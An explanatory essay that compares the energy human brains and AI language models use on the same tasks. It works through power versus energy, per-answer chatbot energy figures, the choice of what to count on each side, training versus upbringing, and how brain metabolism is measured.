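# Comparing the energy efficiency of brains and AI systems on the same cognitive tasks

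## Power, energy and the 20-watt comparison

Human brains and AI systems can now do many of the same jobs, from answering questions to writing computer programs. The brain gets its energy from food, while AI systems run on electricity, mostly in data centres. Comparing their energy efficiency means working out how much energy each uses to do the same work equally well.

Most popular comparisons start from the brain's power use of about 20 watts, a figure that comes from the oxygen and glucose it consumes. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, likened this to a lightbulb and contrasted it with the vast computing infrastructure that AI can require. The best-known version is in *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the researcher Advait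 Madhavan wrote that the brain performs the equivalent of a billion billion mathematical operations a second on 20 watts. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, needs 20 megawatts to do the same, a million times more. Scientists also make this claim in journals. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) put the brain's power at less than a millionth of the largest supercomputer's.

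Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it. Altman said AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure.

Both claims could be true at once, because Madhavan was talking about power and Altman about energy.

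### Watts and watt-hours

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt is one joule (J) per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 20 joules every second and 1,200 every minute. Electricity bills use larger units based on the watt-hour (Wh), the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules.

A high-wattage device can use less energy than a low-wattage one if it runs for a short enough time. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils in three minutes uses 100 Wh. A 20-watt lamp left on for ten hours uses 200 Wh, even though the kettle draws 100 times as much power.

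A brain running at 20 watts uses 480 Wh a day. Spalding (2026), in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, estimated the brain's daily use from food intake, allotting it about 340 of the 2,700 calories a person eats in a day, and got 0.4 kilowatt-hours (400 Wh). That is 16 or 17 watts, and the difference from 20 is small compared with the factors of a thousand and a million in this debate. A watt-hour runs a 20-watt brain for three minutes.

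### How much work the watts do

The simplest 20-watt comparison is between a brain and a single AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, which draws hundreds of watts. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, objects that this "neglects the relative throughput of these systems", meaning how much work each does in a given time.

*How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that an H100 chip, together with its share of the server and data center, draws about 1,050 watts while it answers chatbot questions. That is about 52 times the brain's 20 watts. But a typical answer of about 400 words takes roughly one second of the chip's time, so the chip produces something like 3,600 answers an hour. To match its energy use per answer, a person would have to produce an equally good answer every 52 seconds, or nearly 70 an hour. The chip is more energy efficient than a brain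 only if it does more than 52 times as much work in an hour, and whether it does depends on the task.

No chatbot user gets an answer in one second, because the chip works on many people's questions at once, which engineers call batching. At every step the chip has to move the model's billions of stored numbers out of memory. This takes about the same energy whether one person is waiting or fifty, so the energy per user falls as more people share the chip. People cannot batch, as Olin-Ammentorp notes, but a brain is efficient while serving only its owner. A chip with too few requests spends most of its energy moving the model out of memory. The low energy figures for AI therefore apply to busy services, and a model that one person runs alone on the same hardware can be much less efficient.

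The same reasoning applies to a whole data centre. When ChatGPT had 300 million users who sent a billion messages a day, Epoch AI worked out that answering them would take about 12.5 megawatts. That is the power of 625,000 brains, or 0.04 watts per user. Neither figure shows whether the AI was more efficient than a brain. The total was shared among 300 million people, and the figure per user, though 500 times smaller than a brain's 20 watts, covers only about three messages a day, while the user's brain did a great deal else in that time.

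Wattage alone is sometimes enough to compare energy use. Madhavan's post also mentions the board game Go, where a machine that can beat the best human player takes tens of thousands of watts and the grandmaster's brain takes 20. If both play the same match to the same clock, and the machine does nothing else meanwhile, the power ratio of a thousand or more is also the energy ratio, but companies do not run chatbots under these conditions.

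The Frontier comparison does try to hold the amount of work equal, by counting mathematical operations. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, or whether operations are the right thing to count. Madhavan, replying to a reader under the NIST post, cited estimates of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> per second and called the calculation back-of-the-envelope. At the bottom of that range, the brain's advantage falls from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. Operation counts also don't measure useful output, such as a written letter.

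### Where a language model's energy goes

The AI systems in most of these comparisons are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which breaks into "un", "believ" and "able". Epoch AI estimates 0.75 words per token for OpenAI's models, so the 400-word answer above is about 500 tokens. The model runs its calculations again for each token it writes, so long answers use more energy than short ones.

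Developers train a model by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are good. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference. Epoch AI estimated that training a model comparable to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, took 20 to 25 megawatts for around three months. That is more power than the 12.5 megawatts used to answer all ChatGPT users' messages, but inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model.

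Brains don't separate training from use, since a person goes on learning while working. This makes some comparisons very lopsided. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) compares a brain and an AI system on the same energy budget of 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That much energy runs a brain for six years, or 64 graphics chips for 80 hours of training BERT, a language model of that period. This comparison at least uses units of energy, but it sets six years of a person's life against part of one model's training. The same text describes comparing the two on the exact same task as "much more difficult".

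Altman would also count the energy used to educate the human. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, meaning about 20 years of food. Anyone who counts the energy used to train an AI has to decide whether to count the human's education too.

Reasoning models and agents also matter because they multiply the number of tokens processed. A reasoning model writes out long working before its answer, and the user may see only the last few lines. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and works step by step until it finishes a task, which is called an agent run. At each step the model processes all the text so far again, so an agent run that ends in a ten-line fix to a program may have processed many thousands of lines.

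### The energy ratio and the 54-second example

To compare a brain and an AI system on one task, divide one amount of energy by the other:

energy ratio = human energy for the task ÷ AI energy for the same task

Above 1, the AI used less energy. Below 1, the person did.

Epoch AI estimates that a 400-word chatbot answer uses 0.3 Wh. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in busy data centres. An answer that uses 0.3 Wh takes 1,080 joules (0.3 × 3,600), which a 20-watt brain uses in 54 seconds. The chatbot therefore uses less energy than the brain only if a person would need more than 54 seconds to give an equally good answer.

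| Time the person needs | Brain energy | Energy ratio against a 0.3 Wh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100 J (0.03 Wh) | 0.09 |
| 54 seconds | 1,080 J (0.3 Wh) | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 J (3.3 Wh) | 11 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 J (20 Wh) | 67 |

Someone who knows a fact by heart needs about five seconds to say it. That row slightly overstates the chatbot's energy use, because a one-line reply would take less than 0.3 Wh. Typing 400 words at 40 words a minute takes ten minutes, not counting time to think. So for most questions that need a page of text, the AI uses less energy, provided the page is as good as the one the person would have written.

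That condition matters a lot. If the chatbot gets the answer wrong and the user has to ask three more times, the AI uses four answers' worth of energy and the threshold rises to 216 seconds. Similarly, someone who knows no chemistry may never be able to answer a chemistry question, and then the fraction has no human energy figure for its numerator unless the comparison uses a chemist instead.

The 54 seconds also depends on how much energy the answer takes. Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 3.91 Wh for long answers of the kind that reasoning models produce, which have a median of 5,000 tokens, compared with 300 for an ordinary answer. At three minutes of brain time per watt-hour, that gives the person nearly 12 minutes. The time also increases if the AI's side includes some of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*,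 counts a share of that energy and estimates around 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message, which gives the person about 108 seconds.

Altman's claim looks reasonable in this light, though narrower than it sounded on stage. In June 2025 he published a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, which is the energy a 20-watt brain uses in 61 seconds. If that figure is right, AI has caught up in energy efficiency on questions that take a person longer than a minute and that ChatGPT answers equally well, but not on the things people do in a few seconds without noticing. An average over all ChatGPT queries doesn't show how many were of that second kind.

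### The order of the work

A fair comparison starts with a task, a standard the result has to meet, and a rule about which energy to count. The brain's energy use is its power in watts multiplied by the time the task takes, and the model's is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token. Dividing the brain's energy by the model's gives the energy ratio. Every input is uncertain, so the ratio needs a range before anyone builds on it or uses it in a forecast.

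Forecasters care about the ratio because they can use it to estimate how much electricity, and from that how many chips, AI would need to do a given amount of human work. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. He says that on current trends, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of US industry in 2025.

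## What counts as the same task, and which energy to count

An energy ratio means little unless the person and the model did the same task and the comparison counts similar kinds of energy for both. Life-cycle assessment, a method for comparing the environmental effects of products, addresses the same problem by defining two things before any measurement. The functional unit is the work that both products deliver, such as one correct answer. The system boundary is the list of things whose energy counts.

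Published AI figures are often vague about both the task and the energy counted. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) cites OpenAI's and Google's energy figures, which are hard to compare because outsiders don't know exactly what work each one covers. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them to a common energy boundary. Estimates for one short chatbot answer still ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of 100. The five that described the standard ChatGPT or Gemini model or a typical large commercial service agreed within a factor of 1.8.

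### Matching the work

A matched comparison gives the person and the model the same question and documents, and holds both results to the same pass mark. *AI Work Quantization Model* (2025) comes close with a test in which a person and an AI program each read 100 images of handwritten digits and each got 99% right. The person took 67 seconds, which at 21.5 watts of brain power comes to 1,440 joules, or 0.40 Wh. The program took 27 seconds, so it used less energy than the brain only if its computer drew less than about 53 watts. One person's time is weak evidence of how fast people in general read digits, and few jobs have answers that are as easy to mark right or wrong.

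Writing tasks are much harder to match. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, estimated that two language models, ChatGPT and BLOOM, emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than a human writer. They based the human writing time on a magazine article that put Mark Twain's output at about 300 words an hour. They assumed that the AI's page was good enough for its purpose and left out revision because both kinds of draft need it.

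The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk disagreed in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. He pointed out that people often generate many AI texts and pick one, while an author's average output already includes corrections. Twain's 300 words an hour therefore include the time he spent on false starts, but a single ChatGPT query leaves out the discarded texts.

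A study should time people doing the task and describe how skilled they are. If a specialist summarises a contract in 20 minutes and a newcomer takes two hours, the energy ratio against the same AI summary differs by a factor of six. When the question is about replacing paid work, the study should time people who do that work for a living.

A person is sometimes the wrong comparison for an AI system. "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), though he argued that the AI was doing a human collaborator's job. Comparing AI with a person is reasonable for drafting a page, but for correcting spelling the alternative is a spell checker, which uses far less energy than a person or a language model.

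### Energy per success

A model that uses little energy per answer but is often wrong can use more energy per useful answer than a slower model that is usually right. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get one success, so a model that succeeds half the time uses two attempts' worth of energy for each good answer. Someone also has to find out which answers are good, and that person's brain uses 20 watts while checking. This gives:

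energy per success = (energy per attempt ÷ success rate) + (checking time × 20 W)

The checking time has to include time spent on answers that turned out to be wrong.

Bahi's middle estimate for an answer from a reasoning model is 4.7 Wh. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and each answer takes a person four minutes to check. Each correct answer then requires 5.9 Wh for the model's attempts and 1.7 Wh for five minutes of checking, or about 7.5 Wh in total. If a person needs 30 minutes per attempt and is right 90% of the time, and a colleague checks the work in the same way, each correct answer requires 11.1 Wh for the attempts and 1.5 Wh for the checking, or 12.6 Wh in total. The person therefore uses 1.7 times as much energy as the AI per correct answer. Comparing one attempt by each, without accounting for errors or checking, would have given a ratio of 2.1.

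The formula holds only if a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But models often fail the same problem repeatedly, and then a person has to do it. In this example, the AI route would use 4.7 Wh for one attempt, 1.3 Wh for one check and, one time in five, the 12.6 Wh of the human route. That averages about 8.5 Wh, which lowers the ratio to 1.5.

For short chatbot answers, the person's brain can use more energy than the model. Two minutes of checking uses 0.67 Wh of brain energy, twice as much as a 0.34 Wh answer. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that a person spends a minute typing a query and four seconds waiting, and estimated that this time had about 15 times the carbon footprint of the AI's work. The ratio is that large because they assigned the time a proportional share of an American's annual carbon footprint. A 20-watt brain uses 0.35 Wh in that time, about as much as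 the answer. If a human writer would have needed the same instructions, the time spent giving them counts equally for both and doesn't change which uses less energy.

Some researchers who compare AI systems with each other already count failures. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, includes losses and timeouts in each system's cost and running time. It also found that two models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, cost almost the same per task and took almost the same time but produced different amounts of value per unit of energy, so price is an unreliable proxy for energy use.

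### An hour of human work

Even when a human and an AI do exactly the same task, the human's energy figure depends on what is counted. The narrowest count includes only the energy that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, spends on computing, not on sending signals or staying alive. Neuroscientists estimate that this computing uses about 0.1 watts. The widest count divides a whole country's energy use by its population.

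The last column of this table shows how the choice affects one comparison. In it, a person takes ten minutes to write a page, and a chatbot writes an equally good one using 0.34 Wh, Bahi's middle estimate for a short answer.

| What counts on the human side | Energy for one hour of work | Energy ratio for the ten-minute page |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the cortex | 0.1 Wh | 0.05 |
| Task-evoked energy (the brain's extra use above rest) | 1 Wh | 0.5 |
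| Whole brain | 20 Wh | 10 |
| Whole brain, with the other 16 hours of the day charged to an 8-hour working day | 60 Wh | 29 |
| Whole body | 100 Wh | 49 |
| US household electricity per person | 500 Wh | 245 |
| All US energy use per person | 10,000 Wh | 4,900 |

Every row compares the same writer and chatbot, but the results range from the AI using 20 times more energy than the person to using 4,900 times less. Different choices about what to count are the main reason published comparisons disagree so much. For example, *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains* estimates that AI agents are 0.3 to 3 times as efficient as the brain on a task that takes a person 404 minutes, and 2 to 10 times as efficient as the person when the energy used by the rest of the body is included.

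The 60 Wh row counts all the energy a brain uses in a day, 480 Wh, because the brain has to run around the clock to do eight hours of work. Dividing 480 Wh by eight gives 60 Wh per hour of work.

The whole-body figure varies a little between sources. Olin-Ammentorp uses 100 watts. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) uses a world average of 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 120 watts. Dornfeld (2011), in *Considering the energy of labor*, a series of posts about manufacturing, starts from an active person who uses 2,800 calories a day, or nearly 140 watts.

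The household figure is the 29,000 Wh that Ostrovsky gives for an average American household's daily use, divided by about two and a half people and by 24 hours. An article in Communications of the ACM gives a guess of several kilowatt-hours of electricity to support an hour of a writer's work, which is several times the household figure.

For the widest boundary, Dornfeld cites a figure of 40 megajoules per American per hour, or about 11,000 Wh, calculated from 1993 data. He preferred a method that excludes industrial energy, because an analyst comparing workers with machines in a factory already counts it. The related paper *Energy Use per Worker-Hour* gives 30 megajoules, or 8,300 Wh, for an hour of American industrial labour. The same double counting affects AI comparisons. An American's share of national energy use includes some of the data centres' electricity, so the bottom row counts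 some of the AI's energy as the human's.

The rows also mix different forms of energy. The brain and body figures are food energy, the household figure is electricity, and the national figure is primary energy, meaning the energy in fuel and other sources before losses in power stations and refineries. If a power station converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, a 0.34 Wh answer needs 0.85 Wh of fuel, and the ratio in the bottom row falls from 4,900 to under 2,000.

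The energy count could also go further back, to sunlight. A post on the forum LessWrong, *No, AI is just as energy efficient as your brain*, estimated that about 0.35% of the sunlight falling on crops becomes food energy, while about 13% of the sunlight falling on solar panels reaches a computer chip as electricity. The post assumed that an AI equal to a person would need ten gaming chips drawing 2,000 watts in total, against 100 watts for the human body. On those numbers, the AI needs about half as much sunlight as the person. A commenter replied that the brain uses only a fifth of the body's energy. If only the brain is counted, the AI needs nearly three times as much sunlight as the human. The ten chips were a guess, so neither result is reliable, but the exchange shows how easily the choice of which energy to count can reverse the result.

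### An answer from a model

The AI's side has boundaries too. A data centre's electricity goes to the AI chips, to the ordinary processors and memory around them, to machines that stand idle in case of breakdowns or busy periods, and to cooling and power conversion. According to Bahi, Google measured all four for the median text question to its Gemini chatbot. Adding them one at a time gives roughly this:

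| What counts on the AI side | Energy for the median question |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Whole server | 0.20 Wh |
| Whole server and idle machines | 0.22 Wh |
| Whole data centre | 0.24 Wh |

Google also published a figure of 0.10 Wh for the same questions. That figure covers only the chips while they are working, and it comes from a sample of busy machines in the company's most efficient data centres. Most other estimates also leave something out. Only 7 of the 132 energy values in Bahi's database cover all four parts, and none includes the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

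These differences matter much less than the ones on the human side. Counting the whole data centre instead of only the chips roughly doubles the energy. The widest AI boundary in common use also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, as in Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's answer. The figures of 0.10 and 0.6 Wh differ by a factor of six, while the top and bottom rows of the human table differ by a factor of 100,000.

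### Training and upbringing

*Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Altman, speaking at an event in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, argued for counting a person's education alongside a model's training. His interviewer had brought up the claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman replied that critics unfairly compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He counted both 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived toward the human total.

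Reporters understood Altman's conclusion differently. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026) took him to mean that AI has "probably" caught up if the energy spent on childhood and evolution counts. Quiroz-Gutierrez took him to be comparing the energy each side uses to answer a question once both have finished learning. If Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, Altman's claim depends only on whether the person needs more than about a minute to answer.

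In one of several replies from critics, Tom's Hardware pointed out that people invented computers, so AI also depends on the energy used in human evolution and the history of science. This is a good reply, especially since language models learn from human writing. Since humans and AI both depend on that energy, a comparison can leave it out for both.

Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* summarises other critics, who said that Altman ignored the brain's 20 watts. This reply is weaker because it confuses power with energy. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh, a million watt-hours), and whether that is a lot depends on the comparison.

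Others objected on moral grounds. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, and others found it dehumanising to treat childhood as an energy input. No calculation can answer this objection, but it does point to a practical difficulty. Parents don't feed their children in order to get office work done, so it is unclear how much of the energy used in childhood to count towards an hour of work.

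The model's share is easier to work out. OpenAI has not published the training energy of GPT-4 or GPT-5, but the company blog Foxxe Labs gives a rough estimate of 40,000 MWh for training a model like GPT-5. Suppose the model answers a billion messages a day, as ChatGPT did in December 2024, and is replaced after a year. It would give 365 billion answers, so each answer's share of the training energy would be about 0.11 Wh.

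That covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's researchers found that companies use much more computing on experiments and abandoned models, and Ostrovsky shows the final run as less than a quarter of the research total for each of the three companies they studied, including OpenAI. If energy use is proportional to computing, development as a whole takes at least 160,000 MWh, or 0.44 Wh per answer. Adding 0.34 Wh for the answer itself gives 0.78 Wh. But ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in late 2024 and has about a billion now. If messages grew in proportion, the development energy per answer falls to about 0.13 Wh and the total to 0.47 Wh. Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh lies between those two totals.

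The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Ostrovsky writes that the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. That is about 18,000 MWh if it means household electricity, and about 350,000 MWh if it means all the energy Americans use.

The number of users matters even more. A model that took as much energy to develop as the one above but answered a thousandth as many queries would have used 440 Wh of development energy per answer. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT answered ten million queries a day and that OpenAI retrained the model every month. On those assumptions, training accounted for 1.84 of the 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide they attributed to each query.

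Dividing development energy by the number of answers also counts a short answer and a long agent run equally. Bahi puts one task delegated to a coding agent at 150 Wh, as much as 440 short answers. Dividing development energy in proportion to the energy each task uses would assign the agent task 440 times as much as a short answer, and would make the short answer's share smaller than the figures above.

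A person's brain uses 3.5 MWh over 20 years of upbringing, which has to be spread over their working hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so upbringing adds 44 Wh to each one, more than twice the 20 Wh the brain uses during that hour. For the whole body, upbringing takes 17.5 MWh and adds 219 Wh per working hour.

People also use what they learned as children outside work. Spread over 60 adult years of 16 waking hours a day, the brain's 3.5 MWh comes to only 10 Wh an hour.

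Without counting learning, the person uses about 10 times as much energy as the model on the ten-minute page, 3.3 Wh against 0.34 Wh. Including learning raises the model's energy to 0.78 Wh. The person's rises to 10.6 Wh if all the energy of upbringing is assigned to working hours, which makes the ratio 14, or to 5 Wh if it is spread over all waking hours, which makes the ratio 6. So for a model with hundreds of millions of users, counting both kinds of learning, as Altman demands, changes the ratio little, and whether it helps his case depends on how the energy of upbringing is allocated.

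Olin-Ammentorp compared the total energy used for learning, without dividing it among answers, and found the brain far more efficient. He estimated that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, uses about 22 MWh, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Models of that size are small today. Foxxe Labs estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, took about 21,600 MWh, or roughly a thousand times the energy of those 25 years of human life.

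A person's education serves only one worker, though, while Meta's model can run in as many copies as there are chips for it. Training it took as much energy as producing 72 billion answers at 0.3 Wh each, and a service handling a billion messages a day would produce that many in 72 days. Olin-Ammentorp's comparison is the relevant one when a system has to keep learning on the job or has few users, because the training energy is then spread over few answers.

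### Energy a person would use anyway

Most of the human table is open to a serious objection. People eat, heat their homes and keep their brains running whether or not they write a page, so only the extra energy that writing it causes should count. Economists call this the marginal energy.

Pauliuk made a version of this argument against Tomlinson and colleagues. They had divided an American's annual carbon footprint of about 15 tonnes by the hours in a year and attributed the resulting 1.7 kilograms to each hour of writing. Pauliuk replied that this footprint includes holiday travel, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing, and that he would count food and office space instead.

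Taken strictly, the objection also excludes most of the writer's food energy. A brain at rest uses nearly as much energy as a brain at work, so ten minutes of writing adds only about 0.17 Wh, half of what the chatbot uses. But the writer's computer also counts if it would otherwise be off. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that a laptop uses 75 watts, which is 12.5 Wh in ten minutes. Including it brings the writer's total to 37 times the chatbot's. The person using the chatbot also has a laptop on while typing the request and reading the answer. Two minutes of that at 75 watts would add 2.5 Wh to the AI's side and reduce the ratio to about 4.

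Olin-Ammentorp rejects the marginal approach for brains. He argues that the brain's background work isn't "optional" and so should count toward the energy used for each word a person produces. A brain that stopped regulating the body could not write anything. This upkeep is part of running a brain, much as standby power is part of running a server.

The marginal rule also has to apply to both the person and the AI. When someone sends a chatbot one more question, the model is already trained, the servers are already on, and the chips may already be processing a batch with room for another request. The extra energy is then less than 0.34 Wh. Counting only the extra energy for the person but a share of the total for the AI makes the AI look less efficient than it is.

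Over several years, however, companies build data centres and train new models because people send more questions, but the number of people in the world doesn't depend on how many pages need writing. When an office gives a page to a chatbot, the writer goes on eating and heating a home, so the world's energy use rises by whatever the chatbot uses, less any saving on laptops and offices. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the time people save may also lead to new environmental harm. For emissions, I think this makes the objection decisive against the bottom rows of the table.

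Life-cycle assessment has no settled rule for whether to count human labour. Rugani, Panasiuk and Benetto (2012), in *An input–output based framework to evaluate human labour in life cycle assessment*, observed that most assessments leave it out and give no clear reason. Dornfeld argued for including it because a worker, like a machine tool that is made and eventually scrapped, "must have a childhood and an end of life". He wanted to divide national energy use among workers only. That makes sense for comparing two economies that support different numbers of workers, but it doesn't show how energy use changes when one company automates one task.

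### Which boundary suits which question

For an engineer who wants to know how efficiently brains and machines turn energy into finished work, the natural comparison is between the whole brain and the whole data centre. Both boundaries include the upkeep the work depends on, and both leave out households and learning. An engineer designing chips might prefer to compare computing in the cortex with computing on a chip, but would learn little about finished tasks from the result. Any comparison should state which boundaries it uses, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) insists in proposing its own efficiency measures.

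Someone asking whether switching to AI would cut emissions needs to count the energy use that the switch would change. For human work, that means laptops, office heating and commuting, if these fall. For AI, it means the data centre's electricity and, over the long run, new hardware and further training. The answer should be in carbon dioxide rather than watt-hours, because generating a watt-hour from coal emits far more carbon dioxide than generating one from solar.

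In forecasting, by contrast, any human boundary works if the forecaster uses the same one throughout, because the human's energy cancels out. To estimate the electricity AI would use for an hour of human work, the forecaster divides the human's energy for that hour by the energy ratio. That is 20 Wh ÷ 10 for the whole brain and 10,000 Wh ÷ 4,900 for all US energy use, and both give 2 Wh. Dividing the brain's 20 Wh by the whole-body ratio of 49 gives 0.4 Wh, which is five times too low.

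A forecast has to count all the energy used for AI, including failed attempts, idle machines and development, because power stations have to supply all of it. The forecaster also has to choose a unit of work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates AI's work in units equivalent to a human workday, but says completed tasks might be a better measure because AI work may not divide neatly into human days.

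## How much energy the brain uses while thinking

Any error in the 20-watt figure for the brain throws off the energy ratio between brains and AI systems by the same factor. Researchers estimate the brain's power use from how fast it takes in glucose, the blood sugar that supplies almost all its energy. This works because the brain stores very little energy, so it uses glucose about as fast as it takes it in.

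### From blood sugar to 20 watts

In a brain-scanning study, *Hyperglycemia selectively increases cerebral non-oxidative glucose consumption without affecting blood flow*, people with normal blood sugar used 30.7 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams of brain per minute, which is about 5.5 milligrams. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and a gram of glucose releases 15.6 kilojoules when it burns completely. So:

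- 5.5 mg × 14 = 77 mg of glucose a minute for the whole brain
- 77 mg × 15.6 J per mg = about 1,200 J a minute
- 1,200 J ÷ 60 seconds = 20 W

Oxygen use provides a check, because the brain needs oxygen to burn glucose. *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes Seymour Kety, a pioneer of these measurements, who put the brain's oxygen use at about 3.5 millilitres per 100 grams per minute, or about 50 millilitres per minute for the whole brain. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 17 watts. Physiologists often round to 20 joules, which gives about 16 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), also gives about 17 watts.

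Burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen, so the two methods would agree if the brain burned all its glucose. *A systematic meta-analysis of oxygen-to-glucose and oxygen-to-carbohydrate ratios* (Blazey, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults at rest and found a ratio of 5.46, which means about 9% of the glucose is not burned. Some of it leaves the brain as lactate, which still holds most of the glucose's energy. Some may be used to make new fats and proteins.

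Taking 9% off 20 watts leaves 18, which explains only part of the gap. Duffy, Ainslie and colleagues (2026), in *Brain aerobic glycolysis is stable during adulthood*, found a larger shortfall in 239 healthy adults. On average, each litre of blood passing through the brain lost 0.58 millimoles of glucose but only enough oxygen to burn 0.49. About 16% of the glucose therefore goes unburned, which reduces 20 watts to 17. The standard reference values imply the same shortfall. *Metabolic compartmentalization between astroglia and neurons in physiological and pathophysiological conditions* gives them as 31 for glucose and 156 for oxygen, a ratio of 5.0, although it reports the ratio as about 5.5.

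The brain takes in fuel energy at a rate of 20 watts but releases closer to 17 watts. Using 20 makes AI look slightly better than it should. At 17 watts, the 54-second threshold for a 0.3 Wh chatbot answer becomes 64 seconds.

### Blood samples and brain scans

Kety and Carl Schmidt introduced the older of the two main methods in 1945. A doctor puts one thin tube into an artery in the arm and threads another up the jugular vein to the base of the skull, where more than 97% of the blood comes from the brain. The brain's use of glucose or oxygen is the difference in concentration between blood samples from the two tubes, multiplied by the blood flow. In Duffy and colleagues' volunteers, the blood lost an average of 0.58 millimoles of glucose and about 2.9 millimoles of oxygen per litre. At a normal resting adult flow of 53 millilitres per 100 grams of brain per minute, that comes to 31 micromoles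 of glucose and 156 of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, the same as the reference values.

The oxygen figure deserves more trust than the glucose figure because measurement errors affect it less. The brain takes only about a tenth of the glucose that passes through it, so a 1% error in measuring either blood sample shifts the difference between them by about 10%. The brain takes 35% of the oxygen, so the same error shifts that result by only about 3%. Anxiety can also distort the readings, since the ratio of oxygen to glucose falls when people are aroused, and no wait between inserting the tubes and taking blood is mentioned in more than half of Blazey and colleagues' 47 studies. The method gives one number for the whole brain in a steady state, so it can't track a ten-second thought.

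Positron emission tomography (PET) can show where the brain takes up glucose. Researchers inject FDG, a radioactive relative of glucose, which cells take in and begin to process. It gets stuck after the first step, and a scanner maps where it has collected. The scan therefore measures glucose uptake but not whether the cells burn the glucose. Researchers use a conversion factor to estimate glucose uptake from FDG uptake, and Blazey and colleagues excluded PET studies from their analysis because that factor is uncertain. Traditional scans add up uptake over many minutes, though newer versions can follow changes in under a minute.

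Glucose use alone can be a misleading measure of how hard the brain is working. In the hyperglycaemia study, raising people's blood sugar increased their brains' glucose use by 9%, but the extra glucose went unburned and blood flow didn't change.

Glucose measurements also miss other fuels. When blood lactate is high, as during hard exercise, lactate can supply 30% to 50% of the brain's energy. This omission hardly matters for desk work.

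### Differences between people

Brain energy use varies a good deal among healthy adults. *Glucose metabolism following human traumatic brain injury* reports that 31 awake volunteers averaged 4.46 milligrams of glucose per 100 grams of brain per minute, with a standard deviation of 1.16. For a 1.4 kilogram brain, that is 16 watts on average, and about two thirds of people with brains that size would use between 12 and 20 watts. Some of that spread is measurement error. Differences in brain size add more variation, since a 1.2 kilogram brain running at the standard rate uses 17 watts, compared with 20 for a 1.4 kilogram brain.

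Children's brains use more energy than adults' brains. According to *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), a review of the energy used in mental work, the brain's share of the body's energy use peaks at almost 45% around the age of five. For a child who uses 1,400 calories a day, that would be about 30 watts. The estimate of 3.5 MWh for 20 years of upbringing, which assumes a 20-watt brain, is therefore probably a little low. The evidence is thin because doctors are reluctant to put tubes or radioactive tracers into healthy children. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* notes that most of the data come from young patients, many of them with epilepsy or suspected brain damage.

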